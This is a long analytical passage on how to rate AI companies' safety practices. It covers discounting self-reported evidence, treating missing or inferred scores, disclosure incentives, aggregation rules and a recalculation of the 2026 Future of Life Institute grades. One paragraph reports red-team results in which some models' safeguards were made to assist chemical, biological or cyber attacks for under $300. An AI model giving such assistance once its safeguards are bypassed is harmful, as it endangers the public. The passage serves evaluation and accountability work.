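Shrinkage reduces the indicator's influence even more than weighting does. The best argument for it is that half of the apparent difference is probably error, so a rater who counts it in full will often reward or punish companies for differences that aren't real. This is convincing if *r* = 0.5 comes from data, but if the rater guessed it, the discount may hide a real difference.

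Subtracting a fixed bias and publishing ranges both avoid the problem, because they preserve the full difference between companies with the same type of evidence. A rater who prefers to shrink scores can at least publish each indicator's weight before the discount and its actual influence afterwards.

### Whether anyone should trust the numbers

In industries such as oil and rail, companies write safety cases, documents that use evidence to argue that a system is safe enough to operate. Engineers have argued for years about whether to put numbers on confidence in safety. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway reviewed twelve ways to calculate how much confidence such an argument deserves, and found examples where nine of them gave implausible answers. Several of the twelve are based on Shafer's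 theory, and one uses a weighted average.

In one example, a system has 21 hazards and good evidence that engineers have dealt with all of them. The technique gives the overall safety claim a support score of 0.801. If the score for one hazard's evidence falls from 0.80 to 0.05, the overall score falls only to 0.765, because the other evidence offsets the loss. If the analyst then describes 19 of the hazards as one, the overall score drops to 0.079, although the system and the evidence have not changed.

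Shrinkage has the same weakness. Suppose a rater replaces the capability testing indicator with three indicators, for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Lab A reports 90 on each, and an outsider gives Lab B 70 on each. With five equally weighted indicators and a default of 40, the scores are:

- Lab A: (75 + 75 + 75 + 68 + 55) / 5 = 69.6
- Lab B: (70 + 70 + 70 + 70 + 61) / 5 = 68.2

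Lab B led by a point with three indicators, but now Lab A leads. A rater can prevent this by fixing each topic's weight before splitting the topic into indicators, so that the three new indicators share the original third of the weight.

*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) defends the use of numbers against this critique. It argues that most of the implausible results occur because the techniques calculate confidence before checking whether the argument is sound. In its method, reviewers first look for reasons to doubt each claim and confirm that the conclusion follows from the claims. They send an argument with a failed claim back for revision, so strong evidence for other claims can't offset the failure.

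They also consider it contrived to divide claims arbitrarily. If someone splits one test campaign into ten parts, each part is weaker evidence than the whole, so confidence in each should be lower. This is a good answer for test data, but it doesn't help much with Lab A, because a rater who sets *r* by type of evidence would give all three new self-reports the same 0.7.

The soundness check is also harder to apply to a scorecard, because a composite is an average of separate judgements, not an argument whose conclusion must follow from its claims. The nearest equivalent would be to investigate any serious failure before calculating the score and to report it separately.

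Bloomfield and Rushby used to calculate confidence in a whole argument by multiplying the confidence in each claim, so ten independent claims with 95% confidence each gave only 60%. They no longer recommend this for general use because the results were too low and gave little information about the argument.

Another formula in their paper has the same form as shrinkage:

overall risk = *P* × (risk if the argument is right) + (1 − *P*) × (risk without the argument)

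*P* is the probability that Lab A's claim about its safeguards is right. For the default, the rater could therefore estimate how the safeguards would score if the claim were wrong, rather than use a typical company's score. If that estimate is 30 and *P* is 70%, the adjusted score is 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 30 = 65. A careful rater would consider more than two possibilities, since the claim could also be wrong in a minor way.

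Graydon and Holloway's most serious objection is that nobody has a trustworthy source for the numbers that go into these calculations. They warn that a precise result can make people trust a guess. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this danger and mention the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, where managers relied on risk estimates that were too low while engineers seriously doubted its seals. But words can mislead too, as they did before the Bay of Pigs invasion, when officials disagreed about what a "fair chance" of success meant, which contributed to the failure.

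A formula that looks sensible on one example may still be wrong. Graydon and Holloway found that people who proposed techniques usually supported them with a single plausible example. The strongest other evidence they found was an experiment with 31 master's students and a survey of 21 safety experts, 13 of whom agreed that a technique would make assessments more accurate. Neither showed that the technique gave correct answers. Comparing Lab A and Lab B likewise shows how the rules behave, but not which rule is the most accurate.

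Graydon and Holloway suggest three tests. Different people should get similar results from the same argument, writing the argument in a different acceptable way should not change the result much, and lower confidence should correlate with more accidents. AI raters could run the first two tests now by giving several teams the same evidence and letting them divide the indicators differently.

Raters could test the formulas against later outside checks instead of accidents. If an outsider scored Lab A's safeguards at 66, shrinkage toward 40 would have been off by 2 points, subtraction by 4, multiplication by 10 and the undiscounted score by 14. One case could easily favour the wrong formula, so raters would need dozens, and they would have to record their discounted scores before the checks took place.

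## How to score what is missing or inferred

Every discount formula starts from a score, but raters often have no evidence on which to base one. They must then leave the indicator blank or estimate its score, and either choice can change the ranking.

### Four causes of a gap

A blank looks the same on a grading sheet whatever caused it, so a rater should record the cause.

The rater may have asked for information and received no answer. The Future of Life Institute emailed its survey to nine companies on April 20, 2026, and four never returned it.

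A blank may mean that nobody asked the company. If a rater only searches the web, a blank means the search found nothing. The company may still have a good policy in a language the rater didn't search.

The information may be legitimately secret, like the details of how a lab protects its model weights.

In other cases, the rater may already have replaced the blank with an estimate. This gap is the easiest to miss because the estimate looks like any other score.

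### Three scores for one company

Mushkani, in *Measuring What Matters*, deals with gaps by giving each company three scores. The AI Pluralism Index rates how much influence the people affected by AI have over it. That is a different subject from safety, but the arithmetic would work for any composite. The index has four equally weighted parts: participatory governance, inclusivity and diversity, transparency, and accountability. Raters give each indicator a score from 0 to 1 or mark it unknown, then calculate four figures for each part:

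- evidence score = sum of known scores / number of all indicators
- known-only score = sum of known scores / number of known indicators
- optimistic score = (sum of known scores + number of unknown indicators) / number of all indicators
- coverage = number of known indicators / number of all indicators

Unknowns count as zero in the evidence score and as full marks in the optimistic score. The overall figures are averages of the four parts. Within each part, the evidence score equals coverage times the known-only score, and the optimistic score is higher than the evidence score by 1 minus coverage.

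In the pilot, OpenAI had the highest known-only score, 0.32, with about 40% coverage. Anthropic came next with 0.20 and about 28% coverage. Median coverage was near 18%, and many of the other organisations scored around 0.14. If coverage is similar across the four parts, the other two scores are roughly as follows.

| | Coverage | Unknown = 0 | Known only | Unknown = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 40% | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.73 |
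| Anthropic | 28% | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| A typical organisation | 18% | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.85 |

The order reverses in the last column because the companies with the most unknowns have scores that could rise the most. With ranges this wide, the pilot mostly measures which companies publish documents rather than which have the best practices.

The pilot scores are also almost proportional to coverage. OpenAI's score is 0.8 times its coverage, Anthropic's is 0.7 times, and the typical organisation's is about 0.8 times. This would happen if the unknowns had counted as zero. Mushkani labels the scores known-only, and companies that publish more may do better on what they publish. But if OpenAI's 0.32 were its evidence score, its known-only score would be 0.80, so anyone who wants to use the figures should recalculate them from the index's published data.

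Mushkani recommends the evidence score for procurement and safety-critical uses, with minimum levels for the total, each part and coverage. For research comparisons and tracking over time, Mushkani recommends the known-only score with the full range beside it. The first recommendation is sound because a buyer can demand documents and refuse to buy without them. The second is riskier because a known-only score can fall when a company starts to disclose something it does badly, even if its conduct hasn't changed.

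### Lab A leaves a question unanswered

Suppose the rater of Lab A and Lab B adds a fourth indicator, incident reporting, which covers whether a lab tells the authorities about serious failures. Lab A doesn't answer. Lab B describes a mediocre system and gets 50, which lowers its mean from 70 to 65.

| How the rater treats Lab A's blank | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| As 0 | 60 | 65 |
| Leaves it out | 80 | 65 |
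| As 100 | 85 | 65 |

Lab A leads unless its incident reporting deserves less than 20.

If blanks are left out of the average, a company gets a higher score by not answering whenever its honest answer would score below its average on the other items. Lab B, for example, would have kept its 70 if it had said nothing. Counting a blank as zero removes this incentive, but it treats a lab that nobody asked as if it had no reporting system.

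The range from 60 to 85 is also too narrow, because Lab A's 70 for whistleblower protection is an inference. The rater has direct evidence on only two of the four indicators. If the other two are treated as unknown, Lab A gets 42.5 when they are scored as 0, 85 when they are left out, and 92.5 when they are scored as 100. The range is then 50 points wide, twice as wide as before.

### When silence is bad news

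In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why silence can be a sign of bad news. Suppose companies' true scores range evenly from 0 to 100, and any company can prove its score for free. If a rater gives silent companies the average, 50, every company above 50 will disclose. Those still silent average 25, so the rater lowers the guess to 25, and every company above 25 discloses. The process continues until only a company with a true score of 0 has no reason to disclose.

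The argument needs strong assumptions. According to *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), it works when disclosure costs nothing and everyone knows that the company has the information. The paper extends the theory to how old the evidence is. If certifying a result costs anything, companies with recent results certify them and companies with old ones stay quiet. A rater who finds an undated test should therefore suspect that it is old.

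Inferring a poor score from a company's silence also assumes that the company can prove what it discloses. A lab that can claim a 70 without evidence has no need to stay silent, so the inference works much better for audit results than for survey answers. If a rater gives every blank a zero, companies may make more claims without providing more evidence.

Even when the assumptions hold, people may not infer that silence means bad news. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a simple game in which a sender with private information chose whether to reveal it to a receiver. The theory predicts that all senders except those with the worst news will disclose, but senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence. How much senders withheld was closely related to how they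 expected receivers to react, and those expectations were accurate on average.

Scorecard readers rarely get feedback, because they seldom learn what a silent company was hiding. If they think like the players in the game, they will give too much credit to a company with blanks, and the company may expect them to. A regulator with experience of evasive companies might be harder to fool. The rater should tell other readers what a blank probably means instead of leaving them to work it out.

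### Other reasons to stay silent

Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, bring the exceptions together in one model. Each company has a private cost of disclosure, which might include paying for verification, the risk of a lawsuit, helping competitors or collecting the data. The cost is infinite if the company has no information to disclose. A rational guess for a silent company, *P*, then satisfies:

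*P* = average true score of the companies whose score is below *P* + their cost

If disclosure costs every company the equivalent of 10 points, and scores again range evenly from 0 to 100, companies below 20 stay silent and *P* is 10. Suppose instead that a share *q* of companies can't disclose at all, however good they are, while the rest can do so for free. The equation then gives:

*P* = 100 × √*q* / (1 + √*q*)

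If one company in five can't disclose, *P* is 31, which is far above zero but well below the overall average of 50. Lab A needs 20 on its blank indicator to tie with Lab B, so on this reasoning it would keep its lead if more than about 6% of companies couldn't disclose.

A guess of 31 is right on average but wrong for most companies. Companies that can't disclose score 50 on average, and those that are hiding something score about 15 on average. The rater can improve the guess only by finding out which group a company belongs to.

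Bertomeu and colleagues also fitted their model to managers' forecasts of company earnings. Many of the forecasts contained bad news, which standard models with one fixed disclosure cost can't explain, and the estimated costs were high and varied widely. If a few companies are disastrously bad, a moderately bad one may disclose despite the cost to show that it isn't among them.

Disclosure can be expensive or legally risky for AI companies. A small lab may not be able to afford even a limited outside audit, which costs $300,000 or more. OpenAI and Google face wrongful-death lawsuits over their chatbots, and such lawsuits give a company a legal reason to say little about its safeguards, even good ones. But companies whose products cause more harm get sued more often, so silence for legal reasons can still be a sign of poor safety.

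Confidentiality is easier to deal with. The AI Pluralism Index gives no credit for private assurances or for documents under a non-disclosure agreement, because the people affected can't inspect them. It gives credit for an independent audit with a published scope, method and findings. A lab could therefore show its security arrangements to an auditor, who would publish a verdict without the details. If a lab refuses such an audit, confidentiality is a less convincing reason for the missing evidence.

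### Four companies that did not answer

Disclosure customs also differ between countries. In notes for its reviewers on Chinese regulation, the Future of Life Institute suggests that Chinese companies make fewer voluntary safety commitments partly because they deal with the state in other ways. National rules require them to file their algorithms, assess security before release and label AI-generated content. Penalties include fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover.

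A rater can reasonably infer from these rules that a large Chinese developer labels its output. But the notes state that no binding national regulation or standard in China explicitly addresses risks from the most advanced AI, so the law gives a rater little reason to assume that a company tests for dangerous capabilities.

Two Chinese companies, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, ignored the Institute's survey, but so did France's Mistral and America's xAI, and a third Chinese company, Z.ai, answered it. National custom therefore doesn't fully explain which companies ignored the survey.

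The five companies that answered the survey average 1.83 overall on the 4.3-point scale, compared with 0.58 for the four that did not. This gap is weaker evidence than it appears for treating a missing response as a bad sign, because the comparison is partly circular. Answering is itself an indicator, and the answers gave reviewers more good practices to credit. Companies that invest more in safety may also have more staff to fill in surveys.

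Some missing answers are still more informative than others. xAI's lack of response is informative because the company had completed the survey for every earlier edition, but since it skipped all 35 questions, this reveals little about any particular one. A company that answers most of a survey and skips a few questions, as Anthropic and Meta did with those about their evaluators' ties, gives a better clue about the topics it skipped.

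The reviewers disagreed about what a lack of evidence means. On governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found "not much to evaluate", while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against a whistleblower there. All three companies got an F. A clean record is weak evidence when a company has no clear channel for complaints, but it is different from a record of retaliation, and readers can't tell from an F alone which of the two a company has.

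Sometimes an outsider can fill a gap without the company's help. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, tested how much an attacker would have to spend to make four models reliably assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, but those of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300. Google DeepMind had answered the Institute's survey and xAI had not, so a rater who judged these safeguards by whether the company was willing to answer would have been wrong about Google DeepMind.

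### Estimates that lose their labels

Readers of *EvalSafetyGap* can easily lose track of which numbers are estimates. One table scores ten models from 0 to 1 on seven indicators, and a dagger marks 13 of the 70 values as estimated. A second table classifies the source of each value as reported, estimated or mixed, and it shows many more estimates than the daggers do.

| Indicator | Estimated or mixed values | Values with a dagger |
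|---|---|---|
| Capability | 5 (all mixed) | 5 |
| Resistance to a single attack | 3 | 3 |
| Resistance to 100 attacks | 8 | 1 |
| Avoiding sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) | 1 | 1 |
| Privacy | 4 | 3 |
| Transparency | 4 | 0 |
| Auditability | 7 | 0 |
| Total | 32 | 13 |

Only 19% of the values have a dagger, although 46% rest at least partly on estimates. The paper treats the two labels as distinct because a value can combine reported and estimated parts. That could account for the five mixed values, though all five have daggers. It doesn't explain why 19 values listed as estimated in the second table have none.

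Resistance to 100 attacks is the most serious case. The paper contrasts the wide range of these scores (0.15 to 0.52) with the narrow range of capability scores (0.86 to 0.92). But only the scores for Claude Opus 4.5 (0.37) and DeepSeek V3.2 (0.15) come directly from a public source. The highest score, Llama 4's 0.52, is an estimate that is not marked with a dagger.

The paper warns against inferring resistance to repeated attacks from a single-attempt result without stating the attack method and how far the attempts depend on each other. For example, if Claude Opus 4.5 resists 95% of single attacks and each attempt is independent, it would withstand 100 attempts only about 0.6% of the time (0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006), but its reported score is 0.37. A rater who assumed independence would have badly underestimated its resistance, while one who assumed that repeated attempts make no difference would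 have overestimated it.

The estimates then carry over into a composite called Core Safety, the average of resistance to one attack, resistance to 100, sycophancy and privacy. Replacing each estimated input with 0 and then with 1, as the AI Pluralism Index does with its unknowns, gives these ranges for six of the models:

| Model | Estimated inputs (of 4) | Core Safety | Estimates set to 0 | Estimates set to 1 |
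|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 | 0.745 | 0.745 | 0.745 |
| GPT-5.3 | 1 | 0.723 | 0.623 | 0.873 |
| Kimi K2 | 2 | 0.588 | 0.413 | 0.913 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2 | 0.498 | 0.213 | 0.713 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 3 | 0.510 | 0.170 | 0.920 |
| Grok 4 | 4 | 0.548 | 0 | 1 |

The extremes are unrealistic, since even a rough estimate is better than no information. But small errors matter too. If GPT-5.3's estimated resistance to 100 attacks were 0.49 instead of 0.40, it would tie with Claude Opus 4.5.

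According to the table's caption, a dagger marks every composite with an estimated input, but only Grok 4's Core Safety score has one. The scores for DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 should have one too, because two of the inputs to each already have daggers. Going by the source table, nine of the ten composites contain an estimate. The paper doesn't present its table as a ranking, and it sensibly recommends reporting safety behaviour separately from governance. But anyone who copied the Core Safety column into another scorecard would probably assume that nearly all of it was measured.

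### When an estimate is better than a blank

Leaving an indicator out of an average has the same effect as scoring it at the mean of the others. For Lab A, this means giving incident reporting an 80, the mean of its other three scores. An estimate is better than a blank if it is likely to be closer to the truth than that implied score. If comparable labs score 45 on average, with a standard deviation of 15, entering 45 (the shrinkage estimate with *r* set to zero) will probably be closer than leaving the indicator out.

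A rater can test an estimation method by hiding some known values and checking how well the method recovers them, but this requires enough known values. In the *EvalSafetyGap* table, only Claude Opus 4.5 has reported scores for both one attack and 100 attacks, and a rater can't tell from one model how the two scores are usually related.

Leaving a score blank is better than estimating it when the estimate would only repeat something the composite already counts. For example, if a rater infers good whistleblower protection from a lab's good testing, the testing counts twice. A blank may also be better when the evidence, like China's regulations, applies to a whole group of companies rather than one.

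Estimates can also reward companies for withholding information. Lab A gets an inferred 70 for whistleblower protection, the same score Lab B gets for the policy it described. If Lab A's protection deserves only 50, disclosing it would lower the lab's score. When a company has declined to answer a direct question, the rater can remove this advantage by entering the low end of the plausible range. With the earlier range of 45 to 95 for an inferred score, Lab A would get 45 and could raise its score by answering.

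These considerations suggest a different entry for each cause of a gap.

| Cause | What the rater enters | What the rater publishes with it |
|---|---|---|
| The company declined to answer | The low end of the plausible range | The question, the date and any reason the company gave |
| Nobody asked | Nothing until someone has asked | The total with the blank at 0 and at 100 |
| The information is legitimately secret | Nothing, unless an outside body has published a verdict | Whether the company offered an outsider access |
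| The rater has indirect evidence | The best estimate | The method, its error on known cases and a range |

The low score given when a lab refuses to disclose information is partly meant to encourage disclosure, so it shouldn't be treated as a best guess. A rater who wants an accurate estimate of Lab A's safety should use the middle of the range and publish the penalised score separately.

Each estimate also needs a mark that stays with it when someone copies the number or adds it to a total. For a total, the mark should give the share of the weight that is estimated, so GPT-5.3's Core Safety score would be 0.723 (25% estimated) and Grok 4's would be 0.548 (100% estimated). A symbol alone wouldn't distinguish GPT-5.3, which has one estimated input, from Grok 4, which has four.

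## How to combine discounted indicators and report the result

Once every indicator has a discounted score, the rater must combine them and decide what to publish. After shrinkage towards a default of 40, Lab A has 75 for capability testing, 68 for safeguards and 55 for whistleblower protection. Lab B has 70, 70 and 61. The four rules for combining scores below all put Lab B ahead, by 1 to 6 points.

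| Rule | Lab A | Lab B | What a lab can trade off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 66 | 67 | A point on one indicator for a point on any other |
| Geometric mean | 65.5 | 66.9 | A point on a weak indicator for more than a point on a strong one |
| Arithmetic mean, capped at 10 points above the lowest score | 65 | 67 | Strengths for weaknesses, until the cap applies |
| Minimum | 55 | 61 | Nothing |

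### What a company can trade off

An arithmetic mean can hide large differences between scores. The OECD handbook compares two countries with four equally weighted scores each, one with 21, 1, 1 and 1 and the other with 6, 6, 6 and 6. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6. If each country raises its second score by one point, the geometric mean rises by 19% for the country with uneven scores and by 4% for the other. A lab scored by its geometric mean therefore has more reason to fix its worst problem. The choice of mean hardly matters when scores are close together, as with Lab A, whose two means differ by only half a point.

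The handbook also points out that the weights in either kind of mean determine how much a gain on one indicator offsets a loss on another, although people usually read them as measures of importance. If safeguards have twice the weight of whistleblower protection, the arithmetic mean lets a lab offset a one-point loss on safeguards with a two-point gain on whistleblower protection.

With a geometric mean, how much a gain in one indicator can offset a loss in another also depends on the scores themselves. In 2010 the United Nations switched its Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income, from an arithmetic to a geometric mean. NYU DRI's *What the new HDI tells us about Africa* explains that the switch was meant to make an improvement count more the less a country has of something. But Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*,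 calculated that Zimbabwe could now lose a year of life expectancy and still improve its index if annual income rose by 52 cents per person. In the richest countries, a year of life was worth about $9,000 in the index. Zimbabwe had the lowest income of any country, so its income score was close to zero and a tiny increase in income had a large effect on its index.

The same thing could happen with AI companies. Suppose a lab scores 10 for publishing the standing instructions it gives its model and 90 for safeguards, with equal weights. If it raises the first score to 11, its safeguards score can fall to 82 without lowering the geometric mean. With an arithmetic mean, the safeguards score could fall only to 89 without lowering the result. Before adopting a geometric mean, a rater should work out a few of these trades using companies' actual scores.

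A cap limits how much a lab's strengths can raise its total, while a floor sets the minimum score a lab must reach on each indicator to qualify for a grade. With a floor of 60, Lab B would qualify and Lab A wouldn't. But Lab B's whistleblower score clears the floor by only one point, and it would have been 59.5 if the rater had chosen a default of 35 instead of 40. A floor works best for indicators with strong evidence, where the rater's guess at a default can't determine whether a lab passes.

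Another approach described in the handbook compares companies one indicator at a time and ignores the size of the differences. Lab B beats Lab A on two of the three indicators, but with a default of 50, Lab A wins two, because its safeguards score 71 to Lab B's 70. Under this rule, a lab can't offset a weakness with one very high score, but a one-point difference, which is probably noise, counts as much as a 30-point one.

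### When the weakest score should decide

The minimum suits risks where one failure defeats every other protection. The Future of Life Institute notes that people with a model's full weights may be able to remove its safety mechanisms. If a lab has excellent filters but stores its weights carelessly, the filters offer little protection against a thief.

Taking the minimum doesn't suit protections that work in layers. Suppose two labs each use two independent filters, and an attack must get past both to succeed. At the first lab, each filter misses 10% of attacks, so 1% get through. At the second, one filter misses 50% and the other 2%, so 1% get through there too. The minimum would give the second lab a far lower score, although the two are equally safe against these attacks.

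Even where it makes sense to use the minimum, random error makes it too low. Suppose a lab deserves 70 on every indicator, and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 15. On average, the lowest of three scores will be about 57, and the lowest of ten about 47. The lab would therefore look worse just because the rater scored it on more indicators.

The Institute's grading sheets show how much one doubtful number can matter. They list Google DeepMind's results on the five tests in HELM Safety as 0.87, 0.93, 0.94, 0.75 and 0.00. The zero is for BBQ, a test of social bias with three possible answers to each question, so guessing would get about a third of them right. A zero probably means something went wrong with the test or the scoring. Google DeepMind's total would be zero under either the minimum or the geometric mean.

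The published average of 0.87 is the mean of the other four results. Including the zero would lower it to 0.70. Leaving the zero out is defensible, but Mistral's published average of 0.67 includes its score of 0.14 on the same test, which is also far below what guessing would score. Without that result, Mistral would average about 0.81. Raters need to decide how to treat implausible results before they know which model produced them.

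Discounting adds to the problem because Lab A's 55 for whistleblower protection is the average of an inferred score and the default, so it provides little information about the lab. Under the arithmetic mean, the labs swap ranks at a default of 43.75, but under the minimum, Lab B leads at any default below 70. The minimum has therefore become mostly a rating of the evidence. A rater can avoid this by taking the minimum only over indicators with at least moderate evidence and listing the rest as unknown. Lab B would then get 70 and Lab A would get no score, which might suit a licensing authority but would not allow the labs to be ranked.

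### Errors that do not average out

Errors from the same source tend to move together, so averaging reduces them less than it reduces independent errors. For *n* indicators whose errors each have standard deviation σ, and where any two errors have correlation ρ:

variance of the mean = (σ² / *n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

The first part is the usual result for independent errors. The second part appears because each of the *n* errors also varies with the *n* − 1 others. With σ = 15, the standard error of the mean, which is the square root of this variance, is:

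| Indicators | Correlation between errors | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 11.1 |
| 37 | 0.5 | 10.7 |
| 10, five from each of two independent sources | 0.5 within a source, 0 between them | 8.2 |

At a correlation of 0.5, ten indicators provide less information than two independent ones. Adding 27 more from the same source barely reduces the standard error, and no number of them would bring it below 10.6. Getting five of the original ten from a second, independent source reduces it much more.

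Outside tests can share errors too. Two AI models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, judge the answers on four of the five HELM Safety tests. If they mistake a certain style of refusal for a harmful answer, the same mistake can affect all four results. *EvalSafetyGap* warns that measures with the same judge can appear to confirm each other because they share its errors. Comparing companies' scores cancels out the judges' general strictness, but not any preference they have for one company's style.

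Human raters also carry errors from one indicator to another. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) examined ratings of how well corporations handle environmental, social and governance (ESG) issues. A rater that gave a firm a high score in one category was more likely to give it high scores in the others. This "rater effect" explained 15% of the variation in category scores, after controlling for the firm and the category.

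A similar effect could inflate or depress a company's grades in the Future of Life Institute's index. Anthropic leads in five of the index's six domains. It may be better in all five, or its lead may come partly from reviewers who admire its research and grade its governance generously as a result. Readers can't distinguish these explanations from the published averages. The Institute reduces the risk by assigning reviewers to the domains they know best, so not every reviewer grades every domain.

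A rater who publishes a range should treat errors from the same source as correlated, for example by setting all of Lab A's self-reports to their low ends at once. Treating them as independent would make the range too narrow.

### Counting the same fact twice

Many safety indices already give points for outside testing. If the rater also discounts a company's claims because no outsider has tested them, the company loses points twice for the same omission.

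Suppose the rater adds a fourth indicator for outside testing, on which Lab A scores 0 and Lab B scores 100. Both scores are well verified, so they need no discount.

| Method | Lab A | Lab B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three indicators, no discount | 80 | 70 | Lab A by 10 |
| Discount only | 66 | 67 | Lab B by 1 |
| New indicator only | 60 | 77.5 | Lab B by 17.5 |
| Both | 49.5 | 75.3 | Lab B by 25.8 |

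Counting a fact twice is sometimes fair, because one fact can have two separate effects. Outside testers make a lab's claims more credible, and they also find flaws that the lab can fix. The discount should cover the added credibility, and the indicator should cover the fixes. A rater could replace "Did outsiders test the model?" with "Did the lab fix the flaws outsiders found?" If that information isn't available, the simplest remedy is to leave outside testing out of the total and use it only to grade the evidence. A rater who wants to keep the indicator can instead publish undiscounted scores with evidence grades beside them.

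The same problem affects missing answers, since the Future of Life Institute already gives credit for answering its survey. A rater who also entered a low score for every question a company declined to answer would penalise the company twice. The rater should drop the survey indicator before penalising missing answers.

Some facts count twice, with opposite effects on the score. In the Institute's index, a company that releases its model's weights scores lower on protecting safeguards, because users can remove them, but higher on privacy, because customers can run the model on their own computers. Counting the release twice isn't a mistake, since both consequences are real, but the net effect depends on how heavily each reviewer counts privacy.

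The OECD handbook suggests giving less weight to highly correlated indicators but warns against doing so automatically. In one e-business index, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88, and the handbook leaves open whether they measure the same thing. For nine AI companies, a high correlation may just mean that companies that are careful in one area are careful in all of them. Listing the facts behind each score and looking for repeats is more reliable.

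The way a rater groups indicators can also give one topic extra influence. Three of the four governance indicators in the Institute's index concern whistleblowing. If reviewers weighted all the indicators in a domain equally, whistleblowing would make up an eighth of the overall grade. Four of the nine indicators in the Current Harms domain are outside benchmarks, which would together make up about a fourteenth of the grade.

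### Recalculating the 2026 grades

Meta came fourth in the Institute's 2026 index, ahead of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. But in the Current Harms domain, Meta got a D- while the other two each got a C-. This domain draws more on outside benchmarks than the others, so a reader who distrusts company documents might give it more weight.

The table below converts each domain's letter to the Institute's numerical value (C is 2.0, C- is 1.7, F is 0) and combines the values in three ways. The third column weights each domain by its number of indicators, and the last column gives Current Harms half the weight and splits the rest equally among the other domains.

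| Company | Published score | Letters, equal domains | Letters, by number of indicators | Letters, Current Harms at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.55 | 2.68 | 2.61 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.10 | 2.19 | 2.06 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.95 | 2.10 | 1.97 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.05 | 1.06 | 0.91 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 1.02 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 1.09 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.27 |
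| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

The top three keep the same order in every case. Meta stays fourth when the rater weights each domain by its number of indicators or drops information sharing. It falls to sixth only when Current Harms gets half the weight.

Letter grades lose a lot of information. The Institute appears to round down, since it gives 2.66 a C+ and a B- starts at 2.7. A letter can therefore understate a score by almost 0.4 points, and an F by almost 0.7. This explains why the recalculated scores with equally weighted domains are all lower than the published ones. It also explains why Alibaba Cloud moves ahead of Z.ai, which beat it by 0.01 in the published scores. Alibaba Cloud's D- for governance counts as 0.7 and Z.ai's F counts as 0, even if the underlying scores were nearly the same. OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind in the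 last two columns is also small enough that the unrounded scores might reverse it.

OpenAI's score of 2.28 is 0.02 points below the boundary for a C+. It is listed as a C in the Institute's table, down from a C+ in the previous edition, but is described as a C+ in the accompanying text.

Meta's fall to sixth doesn't depend on the rounding. The published totals limit how far the underlying scores can differ from the letter grades, and within those limits Meta would rank below both Chinese companies if Current Harms had 50% of the weight. For either company to pass Meta, Current Harms would need between 38% and 49% of the weight, compared with 17% now. Weighting one of six domains that heavily would require a strong reason.

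Giving Current Harms more weight wouldn't necessarily give outside measurement more weight, either. The grading sheets list all four benchmarks as "Not available" for Meta, so its D- can't be based on them. One reviewer cited Meta's record on children's safety, including a $375 million jury finding, and incidents with sexual companion chatbots. By contrast, Alibaba Cloud had the highest HELM Safety average of any company, 0.98. Because the same domain grade is based on different evidence for different companies, changing the weight of the whole domain is too coarse a way to discount weak evidence, and a rater has to do it for each indicator and company.

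The OECD handbook recommends repeating the calculation with different plausible weights and methods and publishing each ranking with its uncertainty. Based on these figures, an accurate entry for Meta would be "fourth to sixth", with a note that it ranks below fourth only if current harms are weighted far more heavily than the other domains.

### Why raters disagree

Corporate sustainability (ESG) ratings offer better evidence on whether the choice of weights matters. Berg and colleagues compared the ratings that six major agencies gave to the same 924 firms. The correlations between the agencies' overall ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, while credit ratings from different agencies have a correlation of 0.99.

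To find out why, the researchers sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as labour practices. They calculated each agency's score for every category and estimated how the agency combined those scores into its overall rating. Their estimates reproduced the agencies' ratings with 79% to 99% accuracy. They could then divide the disagreement into three parts:

| Source of disagreement | Example | Share |
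|---|---|---|
| Measurement | One agency judges labour practices by staff turnover, another by court cases | 56% |
| Scope | One agency counts lobbying and another ignores it | 38% |
| Weight | Both count lobbying, but one gives it more influence | 6% |

Most of the disagreement would have remained even if the agencies had agreed on all their weights. AI raters therefore have good reason to spend more effort checking evidence than debating whether governance deserves 15% or 20% of the total. This is another reason to doubt discounts that work only by changing weights.

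The split between measurement and scope depends partly on how the researchers defined the categories. If they had matched only identical indicators, they would have attributed all the disagreement to scope. But the results were consistent when they used a different set of categories, and very similar when they repeated the analysis for a later year. Scope may matter more for AI scorecards, since some rate companies' disclosures and others rate their promises or actions.

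The result for one company or country can also change a lot even when the average effect is small. In the OECD handbook's example index of technological achievement, Finland ranks first under all five weighting methods, but South Korea ranks second under one and sixth under another.

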